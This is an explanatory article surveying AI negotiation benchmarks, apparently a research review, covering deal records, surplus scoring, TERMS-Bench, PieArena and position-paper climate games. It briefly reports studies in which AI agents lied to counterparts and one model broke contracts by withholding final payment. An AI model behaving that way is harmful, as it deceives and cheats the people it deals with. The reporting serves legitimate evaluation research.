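# Negotiation Benchmarks Built from Real Deal Documents

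## What a negotiation leaves on paper and what a test needs

A negotiation benchmark is a test in which an AI agent bargains with a counterpart and gets a score for the result. The agent is usually a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, and it receives instructions about whom it represents and what that party wants. The counterpart may be a person, a fixed program or another model. They may bargain over anything from the price of a used car to the terms of a climate agreement. Researchers use these tests to rank models and find their weaknesses.

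Most negotiation benchmarks use invented situations. A smaller group starts from documents that negotiations produce, such as contract drafts, logs of offers, position papers, merger filings and the files of legal disputes. These documents are appealing because an invented game has only the complications its designer thought of. But people write them to close a deal or win a case, and rarely to let a stranger replay the bargaining.

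A playable test has five parts: parties, issues for them to settle, information that each party keeps private, rules about permitted moves, and a score. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar formal definition, which includes the parties, background information such as each side's preferences (which the others may not see), the strategies and utterances that make up the talks, a policy for choosing the next move, and a goal. A signed lease for a shop names the landlord and the tenant and lists the rent, the term and the duty to repair. It doesn't record the rent at which the tenant would have walked out, or who else wanted the shop. A designer who wants to turn the lease into a test has to find those facts elsewhere or make them up.

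Even the permitted moves can be hard to recover. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, repeat an old worry from bargaining theory that researchers seldom know the rules of a real negotiation. A street vendor can name a price, watch the buyer's face and name a lower one before the buyer has spoken, and it is unclear whether that counts as one offer or two. The rules were explicit on eBay's Best Offer platform, which they studied. After the seller's list price, each side could make up to three offers, and every offer lapsed after 48 hours. A benchmark designer can copy those rules, but for a merger that two chief executives worked out over several dinners, the designer has to choose a turn order, and that choice affects the scores. For this reason, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation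 Data*, warn against comparing results across protocols.

### Reservation values, surplus and efficiency

Scoring uses a few ideas from bargaining theory, which a small sale can illustrate. A woman is selling a bicycle. A dealer has offered her $80, so she won't take less from anyone else. The buyer could get an equivalent bicycle from a shop for $120, so he won't pay more. The dealer's offer and the shop's bicycle are the outside options, which each side will take if the talks fail. The $80 and $120 are the reservation values, the worst terms each side would accept. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT course handout, defines this limit as the point where a party's best alternative becomes preferable to starting or continuing the negotiation.

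Suppose a seller who will accept no less than $80 and a buyer who will pay no more than $120 agree on $100. Each gains $20, so the surplus, the total gain from the deal, is $40. At any price *p* between their limits, the seller gains *p* − 80 and the buyer gains 120 − *p*. These add up to 40, so the price affects only how they split the surplus. At $115 the seller would gain $35 of the $40, and her score on a benchmark that measures the seller's share would be 87.5 percent instead of 50.

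An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other available outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Every price from $80 to $120 is efficient, because changing the price only moves money from one side to the other. Walking away is inefficient, because both sides would prefer a sale at $100. When price is the only issue, efficiency therefore means reaching a deal whenever one is possible.

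Efficiency is harder to reach when the parties negotiate a second issue, such as delivery date. Suppose the buyer would pay $10 extra to have the bicycle today, and handing it over today costs the seller $4 in inconvenience. A deal at $100 with delivery next week is inefficient, because at $107 with delivery today each side gains $23 instead of $20. An agent that negotiates only over price has no chance to find such a trade.

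Sometimes the right result is no deal. If the buyer's limit were $70, any sale would hurt at least one side, and a benchmark that counted agreements would reward an agent for pushing one through. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, examined about 265,000 bargaining sequences from American wholesale used-car auctions, where the high bidder and the seller haggle if the bidding falls short of the seller's secret reserve price. About 35 percent of those talks failed. Larsen estimates that in over half of the failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, so the two sides missed a worthwhile trade, and that in the rest no price would have suited both. The auction records list both kinds of failure as "no sale".

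### What each kind of document preserves

The table sets out what a designer can usually expect to find. Individual files vary a good deal.

| Document | Offers | Reasons | Failed talks | Private limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | Final terms only | Almost none | None | None |
| Successive redlines (drafts with one side's changes marked) | Yes, clause by clause | Sometimes, in margin comments | Only if someone kept the drafts of an abandoned deal | Rarely, unless a party's private instructions survive too |
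| Correspondence | Most, except those made by phone or in person | Often | Yes | Occasionally, in messages within one side |
| Position paper | Opening demands | Yes, in the form the party wants others to hear | No, because it predates the talks | Declared limits, which may be bluff |
| Offer log | Every offer made through the system | None | Yes | Rarely; a secret reserve price comes closest |
| Merger filing | Main bids, in summary | Yes, as the board presents them to shareholders | Some losing bids, but few abandoned deals | Valuations, seldom a walk-away price |
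| Dispute file | Claims, and sometimes settlement offers | Yes, argued for a judge | Yes, where the case went to a ruling | Seldom |

Signed contracts are the easiest deal documents to collect, but they contain the least information about the negotiation. They exist only where talks succeeded, so a benchmark designer who relies on them alone has no examples of failed negotiations.

Offer logs include failed negotiations but don't record what the parties said to each other. Larsen's data is about as good as such logs get. According to the NBER, the American economics research organisation that hosts it, each entry includes details of the car, the auction price, the secret reserve price, all offers and counteroffers, and the outcome. The reserve price probably isn't the seller's reservation value, which is rarely recorded. Bargaining starts only after the bidding has fallen short of the reserve,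 and about two-thirds of the talks still end in a sale, which suggests that many sellers will accept less.

Larsen instead inferred the limits from behavior. He estimated buyers' values from the auction bids and put bounds on sellers' values from their responses to the first offer. A seller who accepts $9,000 presumably values the car at no more than that, and one who walks away from $9,000 presumably values it at no less. This method gives a range for sellers across the market but not a figure for any particular car, so a benchmark that replayed one of these sales would still have to assign the seller a limit. A negotiation with no auction before it would provide even less evidence of the limits.

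*Multilateral Trade Bargaining* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2015) uses declassified diplomatic records from the 1950–51 Torquay round of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. The records list offers and counteroffers product by product, and they include the talks between the United States and Britain, which broke down midway through the round. Afterwards, other countries withdrew some of their offers to the United States. Bagwell and colleagues read this as a sign that those countries had been counting on benefits from a negotiation they weren't part of. This is a problem for a two-player test built from one pair's file, because the file leaves out other parties with a stake in the result.

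Correspondence comes closest to containing everything a test needs. In 2017 Elon Musk and the other founders of OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from the period. In one, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" percent. The published messages therefore include a demand, something like a private limit, and the breakdown of the talks.

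The cause of the breakdown is less clear. OpenAI says the others refused to give Musk unilateral control. Musk testified in 2026 that his majority was meant to dilute quickly as investors joined, and that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). To score an agent on this negotiation, a designer would first have to decide whose version to believe.

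### Four origins

"Real" can mean several things in this field, so it helps to sort the material by origin. Deal records, such as the used-car log, the Torquay offers and the OpenAI emails, come from actual negotiations. Role-played records come from people acting out a negotiation with no actual deal at stake. For a scenario modelled on a real deal, a writer simplifies an actual takeover or treaty and adds payoffs. An invented scenario isn't based on a particular deal. Business-school exercises, such as the MBA negotiation scenarios used in the benchmark *PieArena* (2026), can belong to either of the last two groups.

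Role-play is far more common than deal records. Zhan and colleagues catalogue negotiation datasets on subjects from price haggling to job interviews and find that crowd workers playing a part produced most of them. They call for more dialogue from real life. *ACE* (2024), a system for coaching negotiators, uses 40 transcripts of MBA students role-playing car negotiations as a course exercise. *Language of Bargaining* (2023) has transcripts of laboratory participants haggling aloud over the price of a house, also in role-play.

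The laboratory transcripts record real conversations and may be as good as any other source for studying how people phrase an offer, but their stakes differ from those of real deals. In the house-price experiment, neither side got a bonus if the negotiation failed, and most pairs agreed. The car dealers in Larsen's data could buy other cars or wait for other buyers, and they walked away about a third of the time. An agent tuned on the laboratory transcripts could easily learn that talks nearly always end in a sale.

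A benchmark can also be document-grounded, with its parties, issues, moves or scoring drawn from documents, even if it isn't based on a real deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), for example, has agents bargain over 100 real consumer products listed at their real retail prices. The seller must not go below the wholesale cost, but wholesale costs are often not public, so the researchers had GPT-4o estimate them. Any measure of surplus therefore depends on a language model's guess at the seller's reservation value.

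*TERMS-Bench* (2026) has an extension that uses price statistics from a real product catalogue but keeps the simulated counterpart and scoring of its synthetic version. Real catalogues have a much wider spread of prices than the synthetic games, so the extension is a harder test and a check on whether the synthetic results hold up, but it adds no evidence about how anyone bargained over those products.

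A benchmark's title doesn't reliably show whether its data come from real negotiations. The benchmark by Benac and colleagues has "real negotiation data" in its title, but the data are position papers from a climate exercise in which participants played countries. Benac and colleagues describe them as role-play inputs in the paper's appendix.

### Why full correspondence is rarely public

Correspondence holds the most information, but very little of it is available for benchmarks. Parties to a large deal usually sign a confidentiality agreement before they exchange figures, and neither can then publish the exchange without the other's consent. Legal privilege, the rule that shields confidential advice between lawyer and client even from a court, makes still more of it unavailable. An email in which a lawyer advises a client to settle for 12 percent if pressed is the kind of email that privilege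 protects. It would be ideal for a benchmark because it states the client's private limit outright.

Personal data is the other obstacle, and the Enron emails are the standard example. In March 2003 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which was investigating the energy company, posted more than 1.6 million messages from the mailboxes of over 150 senior staff. The messages included social security numbers and bank records, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013). Researchers who had worked with the collection told the magazine not to expect another like it. Email habits had also changed, and "LTOL", for "let's take this offline", had become popular shorthand. The catalogue entry for the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015) describes the cleaned version as about half a million messages without attachments. The missing attachments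 are a serious loss for a negotiation benchmark, because contract drafts tend to be sent that way.

Litigation is the main exception. In 2022 Twitter sued Musk to make him complete his $44 billion purchase of the company, and the court filings made his text messages public. Fortune (2022) quotes an exchange that no signed agreement would contain. Twitter's chief executive objected to Musk's public criticism, and less than a minute later Musk replied that he would not join the board after all and would make an offer for the whole company.

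Filings in the Delaware Court of Chancery are public by default, and anyone who wants secrecy must show a specific harm that outweighs the public interest. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick restated this rule in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk, et al* (2024) and ordered the company to lift many of its redactions. But she let it keep the details of a former employee's settlement sealed, and in a dispute file the settlement is the recorded outcome.

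Records released through litigation are also incomplete. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk, et al*, a letter to the court on Twitter's behalf, Shannon (2022) complained that Musk's side had failed to produce text messages from critical periods, and asked only for those not covered by privilege. Michigan Public's *Texts released ahead of Twitter trial show Elon Musk assembling the deal* (2022) reports that Twitter's lawyers also accused Musk and his financial adviser of destroying evidence by using Signal messages set to disappear. The OpenAI emails were chosen by one party to a lawsuit, which blacked out passages before publishing them. Lawsuits also tend to follow deals that went wrong, so a benchmark built from their exhibits would contain few ordinary negotiations.

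Companies sometimes release records willingly. eBay and the firm behind the used-car auctions both let researchers use their logs, with identities removed. Those logs consist of prices, dates and product details, which are much easier to anonymize than a conversation. Governments also open their archives, but slowly. Economists first saw the Torquay offers about 65 years after the round.

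## Invented games and teaching cases with known payoffs

Most of these obstacles disappear when a designer invents the negotiation. Nobody has to consent to publication, and the designer can set each party's reservation value before the talks begin, so scoring a deal takes only arithmetic. A test built from deal records is harder to publish and score, so it needs some other advantage to justify using it.

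Researchers used invented negotiation games before today's chatbots existed. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues had two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player had private point values for the items, so a hat might be worth five points to one and nothing to the other, and the final split gave each an exact score. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to six parties with a stake in a building project. Each party had secret point values for every option on five issues, and a minimum total it would accept. The researchers could also instruct one agent to be greedy or to sabotage the talks.

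A 2025 reproduction, *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, ran the six-party games on more models and found the comparison between them ambiguous, even though the payoffs were exact. It also found weaknesses in the method for detecting when an agent leaked private information.

### TERMS-Bench and its fixed counterpart

In most of these games the other players are also language models, which makes a bad result hard to interpret. If an agent sells a bicycle for $85 to a buyer who would have paid $120, the agent may have bargained poorly or the buyer may have been unusually stubborn. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the counterpart a fixed program. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the agent and the program negotiate the price of one item, and the researchers know the program's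 private limit and the probability that it will accept any given offer.

At the start of each episode, the program draws a hidden type made up of its reservation value, its urgency (a number from 0 to 1) and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent knows its own reservation value and has to infer the program's type from the prices and messages it receives. According to the TERMS-Bench project page, the two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds. On each turn, the agent makes an offer, accepts or walks away, and attaches a message. The rules forbid taking back a concession, so a seller can't raise an earlier asking price.

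The program never accepts an offer worse than its reservation value. For better offers, the chance of acceptance rises with the quality of the offer, with the program's urgency and with the approach of the deadline. If it doesn't accept, it usually makes a counteroffer partway between its last price and its limit:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation value) + a small random error

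Here λ is the share of the distance between the program's last price and its limit that it gives up in its next offer. If the bicycle seller has a limit of $80 and last asked for $115, a λ of 0.2 makes her next price about $108. Urgent and conciliatory counterparts have a higher λ, and aggressive ones have a lower λ. λ also falls when the agent has just made a large concession, so an agent that concedes quickly gets smaller concessions in return. After the first few rounds, the program may walk away, but only if the current offer is beyond its limit.

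A language model, GPT-5.2, then puts the program's decision into words but does not influence the price. The counterpart has six versions. Two write messages that hint at their true stance, and another two set prices the same way but write noncommittal messages. The fifth sets erratic prices and gives unreliable hints, and the sixth bargains aggressively and uses its messages to apply pressure.

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language-model agents through the same 1,800 episodes. The episodes covered three situations: a deal was possible, a deal was possible and the counterpart was in more of a hurry than usual, or no price suited both sides. In each situation, each agent played 100 episodes against each of the six counterparts, buying in half and selling in the other half. Fixed seeds, the starting numbers from which a computer generates random draws, gave every agent the same limits and the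 same draws.

A program calculates all the scores from the logged actions, so no person or model has to judge the bargaining. The main score is the agent's share of the surplus in episodes where a deal was possible, with a failed negotiation counting as zero. It is the product of two other numbers:

share of surplus = rate of agreement × average share in the deals that closed

GLM-5.1, for example, closed 95.1 percent of the possible deals and took 72.1 percent of the surplus in those deals, which gives 68.6 percent overall. The remaining metrics count deals struck when no price suited both sides, errors in the agent's stated guesses about the hidden type, and serious rule violations, such as an offer beyond the agent's own limit.

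### Why agreement no longer separates strong models

The table has results for five of the 13 agents and for a simple rule that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison. Each offer under the rule moves 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit, whatever the counterpart does.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% |
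| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| 30 percent rule | 99.9% | 38.7% |

Every language model except GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed at least 95 percent of the possible deals. The 30 percent rule shows that this is easy. The counterpart moves toward its own limit over the rounds, so an agent that keeps conceding will nearly always reach a deal. Conceding too much makes agreement even easier. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals of any language model and took a smaller share of the surplus than any other except GPT-4o-mini.

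The strong models still differ in the share of the surplus they capture, which ranges from 52 to 69 percent. The margins of error are about plus or minus one and a half points, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 are too close to rank, but both are clearly ahead of GPT-5.5. Testing whether agents recognise a hopeless negotiation is no longer informative either. Of the 13 agents, only Qwen3.6-Plus ever agreed to a deal when no price suited both sides, and it did so in one episode out of 600 (0.17 percent).

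Because they know the counterpart's rules, Zhang and colleagues can also calculate how a near-perfect player would do against it. GLM-5.1 came closest, with 76.8 percent of that player's result. To find out where the rest went, the researchers replayed episodes and gave the agents extra information. They first supplied the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to each possible hidden type, and then the true type itself. This splits the gap between the agent and the near-perfect player into three parts:

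gap = gain from the exact probabilities + further gain from the true type + what remains

Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities closed only 1 percent of the gap, while giving it the counterpart's true type closed the rest. It could bargain very well against a known limit but handled uncertainty badly. Giving GPT-4o-mini the counterpart's type still left 98 percent of the gap, so its trouble was in acting on the information. A deal record couldn't support this experiment, since nobody knows the original parties' limits well enough to reveal them.

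All 13 models took less of the surplus, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, from counterparts whose messages hinted honestly at their stance than from those whose messages gave nothing away. A good negotiator should do at least as well with the extra information. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the agents to concede too much and that messages applying pressure made their play brittle.

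Small differences in bargaining can add up to a lot of money. In one extension, the agents buy goods for resale. Over 192 purchases, Claude Opus 4.6 made $68,592, while the best simple rule made $48,776. In another, each agent starts with $100 and trades for 50 periods. Each agent played only four sessions. Five models finished with $380 to $443 on average, while GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in two of its sessions.

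The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on the invented prices. When Zhang and colleagues retested 11 agents in the extension, which uses Amazon price histories for 831 real products, the agents' order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order). But the counterpart program is still invented. Its designers drew on research about first offers, concessions and deadlines, and they say they didn't fit it to records of people bargaining. A high score therefore shows skill against this program, which may or may not carry over to people.

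### Scoring a deal after the signature

TERMS-Bench stops when the two sides agree, which is reasonable for the sale of a single item, but the value of a supply contract depends on what the parties do over the months it runs. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary English and then carry it out over 11 simulated weeks. The contract covers the price of each dish, the deliveries and the payments. The caterer has to buy ingredients, and in the harder versions their prices jump, some spoil and some never arrive.

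The agents write their contracts in free text. A separate language model translates each signed contract into prices, quantities, payment dates and up to four kinds of fallback clause, such as permission to replace one dish with others of equal value. A program then calculates what each side can expect to gain if both comply. The researchers checked the translations by hand and found no errors. The method works partly because the researchers require the agents to state the core terms explicitly and limit every deal to the same three dishes.

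Three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) negotiated with each other and with themselves 162 times, and 159 of the negotiations (98 percent) ended in agreement. In 15.1 percent of those agreements, at least one party was worse off than if it had walked away, which a test that only counted agreements would miss.

Nearly all the problems came from uncertainty. In the four easier environments, every pairing of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, but in one of the two hardest, only three of the nine pairings did. None of the negotiated contracts had a clause saying what happens if the tomatoes don't arrive, though one would have helped. A simple program that lowered its demands as the deadline approached got better contracts than the language models, even though it shared none of its private information.

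The 15 percent figure also depends on both parties keeping their word. In a second experiment, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a counterpart that complied as long as they did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. This isn't very surprising, because the models were told to maximize their own gains and the game had no courts or repeat business. Breaches became much rarer when the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or said that the parties would deal with each other again. The models also earned less, which suggests that much of their earlier advantage had come from cheating.

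*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates the economic effects of agreements between six fictional countries. The countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets once a year for five years. A program checks each signed deal, discards any that break the rules, and calculates how many goods are actually traded. An exporter that has promised more than it can produce has to ration its customers. Deals also affect countries that took no part in them. Suppose an importer buys 20 percent of its machinery from one country, 50 percent from a second and 30 percent from a third. If it raises the first country's share to 30 percent, the program cuts the other two to 43.75 and 26.25 percent.

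The final score is an index of economic health that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and progress toward each country's import and export targets. A language model told to reason step by step got agreement on 75 percent of its proposals and scored 57.1. An adaptive agent, which keeps notes on the results of its earlier deals and each counterpart's behavior, scored 68.8.

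Kong and colleagues conclude that agreement is a poor guide to the value of a deal, but their main results support this only weakly. The 75 percent agreement rate and the index score of 57.1 are on different scales, so the gap between them has no meaning. The two measures also rank all five agents in the same order, with the adaptive agent first at 85 percent agreement. The gaps between agents do differ on the two measures. A third agent, which remembers earlier exchanges within a game, reached agreement 80 percent of the time and scored 60.2. The index therefore rose by 3.1 points between the agents with 75 and 80 percent agreement, and by 8.6 points between those with 80 and 85 percent.

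The evidence that learning from results helps is stronger. Over 20 games in a row, the adaptive agent improved from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that forgot everything between games finished at 65.2. But every language-model agent in the study ran on GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in TERMS-Bench. The same team designed both the economy and the winning agent, and it acknowledges that the two may be too well matched.

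### Teaching cases

Business schools and law schools also invent negotiations for their students. A teaching case has characters, a story and confidential instructions for each side, so it reads more like an actual deal than a list of point values. The case writer still chooses the payoffs, even when the case is modelled on a real deal, so teaching cases fall between games about dividing hats and records of real deals.

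*PieArena*, whose latest version dates from November 2026, adapts six scenarios from MBA courses. Two are job offers covering salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. Two are negotiations over a single price. The fifth is a site purchase in which no deal can benefit both sides. The sixth is a licence for an invention that still needs regulatory approval, and it shows how two parties can gain from disagreeing about the odds. If the inventor thinks approval has a 50 percent chance and the company thinks 10 percent, a $1 million bonus payable on approval is worth $500,000 to the inventor, while the company expects it to cost only $100,000.

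The benchmark pairs negotiators in three ways. In mirror-play, a model negotiates with a copy of itself, which shows how much total surplus two equally skilled parties can create. In cross-play, different models negotiate to see which takes more of the surplus. The third pairs a model with a person.

Ranking the models from cross-play is harder than it sounds, because some roles are better than others. *PieArena* uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from contests between pairs. The usual version records only who won, so 51 percent of the surplus counts the same as 95 percent. The extension works with the shares themselves and assumes that

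log-odds of side 1's expected share = skill of side 1 − skill of side 2 + effect of speaking first + effect of the role

With equal skills and no other effects, each side's expected share is half. A lead of 1 in skill raises it to about 73 percent. In the case where a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a quote, the estimated role effect was 0.47, so one of the two roles would get about 62 percent in a match between equally good models, before any effect of speaking order. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage. Including both effects cut the squared error of the predictions by about 16 percent. Without such a correction, a model could rank higher on a leaderboard because it happened to draw better roles, unless every model played each role equally often.

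In *PieArena*, students from one business school negotiated against GPT-5. In 68 negotiations over a single price, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus on average. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, it took 46.2 percent, and the students' small lead was not statistically significant. The paper describes GPT-5 as matching or exceeding the students. The evidence that it exceeded them is good in the price case, but 40 negotiations are too few to rule out a modest human advantage in the job case. The students had just received coaching on negotiations with several issues, and GPT-5 was running with extra software to help it plan and keep track of the talks.

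Haggling over a single price may favor a negotiator willing to bluff, because the other side can't check claims about costs or rival quotes. *PieArena* used language models to judge how often each agent lied, and validated the judges against human annotators. The lie rate of o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, was 6.4 percent in the cases with several issues and 46.8 percent in the single-price case. In cross-play matches, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a somewhat larger share. A company choosing an agent might not want to reward lying, and couldn't detect it from the payoff score alone.

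Exact scoring also requires output in a fixed format. Claude Opus 4.5 produced valid output only 68.3 percent of the time. Often it had settled on the correct terms but added a few sentences of explanation where only the terms were allowed. Such errors matter if the agent has to send its output to a company's ordering system, but they have little to do with bargaining.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, use a teaching case in which people do the negotiating and an AI comes in afterwards. The case, adapted from one at Harvard Law School, concerns a geography teacher who has bought a web domain by mistake and a small-business owner who wants it. The experiment recruited 344 participants online. In half of the conditions, any deal they struck was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they had agreed,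 then proposed a revised contract that would replace the original only if both accepted.

Both sides accepted the AI's revision in 65 of 75 pairs. The AI kept the original price in 73 of the 75 and added other terms, such as a closing date, a payment method and an arrangement for transferring the domain. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements contained any term besides the price, and most of those terms restated the price or the ownership. People offered a revision were happier with their final agreement, rating it 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for the others.

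Yang and Nyarko take the acceptances as a sign that the revised deals left at least one side better off and neither worse off. That is plausible, but they didn't assign payoffs to the terms, so nobody can calculate how much anyone gained. The participants may have accepted because they liked being interviewed, or because a neutral-sounding assistant presented the revision as good for both sides. Yang and Nyarko raise both possibilities and suggest repeating the experiment with payoffs that researchers can score.

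### What known payoffs buy, and what they cost

The case for known payoffs is strong. They allowed Zhang and colleagues to tell a model that misread its counterpart from one that couldn't use what it knew, and they allowed Sajja and colleagues to find that some agreements were worse than no deal. Researchers can also run the same negotiation hundreds of times and change one thing. If a program generates new episodes, an agent is unlikely to have seen the answers in its training data, which is harder to guarantee for a published teaching case or a famous merger.

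The drawback is that the designer has to decide in advance what the negotiation is about. *PieArena* gives its agents a fixed set of issues and the rules for scoring them. Outside a benchmark, negotiators also have to find the issues, and most of the original agreements over the web domain settled only the price. This skill is hard to test with an invented game, because the payoff table has no entry for a term the designer didn't think of, and an agent that proposed an excellent one would get no credit.

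These tests also involve little reading. The agents in TERMS-Bench work from a short prompt, and the caterers and customers write their contract from scratch. None of the games has a task like reviewing an 80-page draft from the other side, where a lawyer may find that a harmless-looking definition on page 6 doubles the client's liability under a clause on page 61.

The authority to agree to a deal is also simpler in the games. When an agent in TERMS-Bench accepts a price, the deal is done. A real purchasing manager may need approval from the legal department and the finance director, who want different things, and the seller may not know which of them can say no. A negotiator who says "I'll have to check with my board" can be telling the truth or using a tactic. *PieArena* lists two further gaps of its own: negotiations among more than two parties, and preferences that are ambiguous or change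 with the context.

A designer could add a long draft, a divided company or an unexpected issue to an invented game, but would have to make up each one and assign it a value. Documents from real negotiations can supply some of that material but seldom include the values, so Benac and colleagues had to construct a scoring system for their climate games.

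## How position papers become a game that can be scored

Benac and colleagues built climate games from position papers that participants wrote while role-playing countries in the Harvard Negotiation Challenge. The team states that these papers are not documents of state policy, so a game can match what a participant wrote for a country without being evidence of what its government wants.

A position paper is a convenient starting point because it sets out a party's demands and often what the party is prepared to do. Benac and colleagues needed both for their game, in which agreements build up through a series of small deals, each committing somebody to a concrete action. Their research with frontline negotiators, who bargain for access to people in conflict zones, had suggested that real agreements form this way.

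### From sentences to numbers

A language model, GPT-5.2, processes the papers in six steps. An invented negotiation between a low-lying island country, a coal producer and a rich donor country can show what each step produces. The island's position paper includes this sentence: "We urge producers to phase out coal, and we will accept outside audits of any flood-defence fund set up for exposed states."

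1. The model extracts the outcomes that each party wants or wants to avoid. The island's sentence contains two that it wants, a coal phase-out and a flood-defence fund.
2. It merges the outcomes from all the papers into one list of shared goals, because different papers describe the same issue in different words. If the donor's paper objects to "yet another climate aid facility", the model should recognise the island's fund. A goal stays on the list only if the model can tie it to explicit evidence in the papers.
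3. It scores every party's stance on every goal, using five levels from strong support to strong opposition. The island seems strongly in favor of the fund. "Urge" could mean moderate or strong support for the coal phase-out, and here the model picks moderate.
4. It extracts the concrete actions that each party could take, such as financing a package or joining an agreement, and merges near-duplicates. The island could accept audits. Phasing out coal goes on the producer's list, if the producer's paper mentions it.
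5. It decides which actions would materially help to achieve which goals. Accepting audits helps to create the fund and does nothing about coal.
6. It marks each goal as gradual or all-or-nothing. A coal phase-out can be half finished, but the fund either exists or doesn't.

The full climate games have 22 parties and 45 goals, so the third step alone produces 990 stance scores. The user then adds settings that don't come from the papers, including the bargaining order and a cost for taking an action.

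The pipeline runs the main steps several times because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The goals and actions are text, so the pipeline groups similar wordings and combines them. It uses something close to a majority vote for the stance scores, the links between actions and goals, and the all-or-nothing labels.

Voting works well against random errors. If five independent runs each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. But voting doesn't help when the model misreads a sentence the same way on every run, because all five runs then give the same wrong answer.

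### The game and its payoffs

In the game, each action becomes a commitment with a value of 0 or 1, starting at 0. A party that agrees to an action changes that commitment's value to 1 and can never change it back.

On each turn, one party chooses a partner and proposes new commitments for one or both of them, up to a fixed number each. The partner accepts if it expects to finish no worse off than if it refused. This comparison replaces a reservation value, so the designer doesn't have to find one in the position papers. The parties receive their payoffs only at the end, which in the climate games comes after about 200 rounds.

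The stance scores form a matrix called G, with a row for each goal and a column for each party. In the invented case, strong support counts as +2, moderate support as +1, and opposition as the same numbers with a minus sign. The other two countries' papers supply the rest of the scores:

| Goal | Island | Producer | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal phase-out (gradual) | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Flood-defence fund (all-or-nothing) | +2 | +2 | −1 |

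The producer also has a coast to protect, so it wants the fund. The donor cares about coal and would prefer no fund.

A second quantity, S, records how far the parties have achieved each goal. For a gradual goal,

S = commitments made ÷ commitments required

For an all-or-nothing goal, S is 1 if the parties have made every required commitment and 0 otherwise. The final payoffs are then

R = GᵀS

where Gᵀ is the matrix G with its rows and columns swapped. In practice, this means multiplying each of a party's stance scores by the S of that goal and adding up the results.

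Suppose the coal phase-out requires the producer to close its old plants and stop issuing permits for new ones. The fund requires the donor to pay in and the island to accept audits. In the first deal, the producer agrees to close its old plants and the donor agrees to pay into the fund. The coal phase-out is now half achieved, but the fund doesn't exist yet because the island hasn't accepted audits. If the talks ended there, the producer's payoff would be (−1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0) = −0.5. It would have closed its plants without getting the fund in return, and it couldn't reopen them.

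In a second deal, the island accepts audits and the producer stops issuing permits. This fully achieves both goals, so the producer's payoff is (−1 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 1.

| Commitments made | Island | Producer | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First deal only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both deals | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The producer could have done better, because the island wants the fund so much that it would accept audits without getting anything in return. If the producer had refused to give up its permits and the island had accepted audits anyway, the producer would have finished with 1.5 and the donor with 0. A finished game is therefore easy to score. Benac and colleagues use the benchmark mainly to compare ways of making a harder decision, which is whether to accept an offer halfway through.

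The payoffs are also sensitive to errors of a single level on the five-level scale in the third step. If the model had rated the producer's support for the fund as moderate instead of strong, both deals together would have been worth nothing to the producer. If it had also rated the opposition to a coal phase-out one level higher, as strong, they would have been worth −1, and the producer would have been better off with no deal.

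Each level of support or opposition also needs a number, and a country's position paper is unlikely to contain anything that determines what it should be. If strong support is worth 2 and moderate opposition is worth −1, a package with one strongly supported term and two moderately opposed terms scores 0. If strong support is worth 3, the same package scores 1.

Another problem is that the formula counts only goals. In the invented case, the donor's money matters only because the donor dislikes the fund. But a donor might like the fund and hope others will pay for it, which is a common position in climate talks. The donor's score for the fund would then be positive, so the formula would treat the donor's own payment as pure gain. The setting for the cost of an action might correct this, but the user has to choose the amount.

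### Five conversions of the same papers

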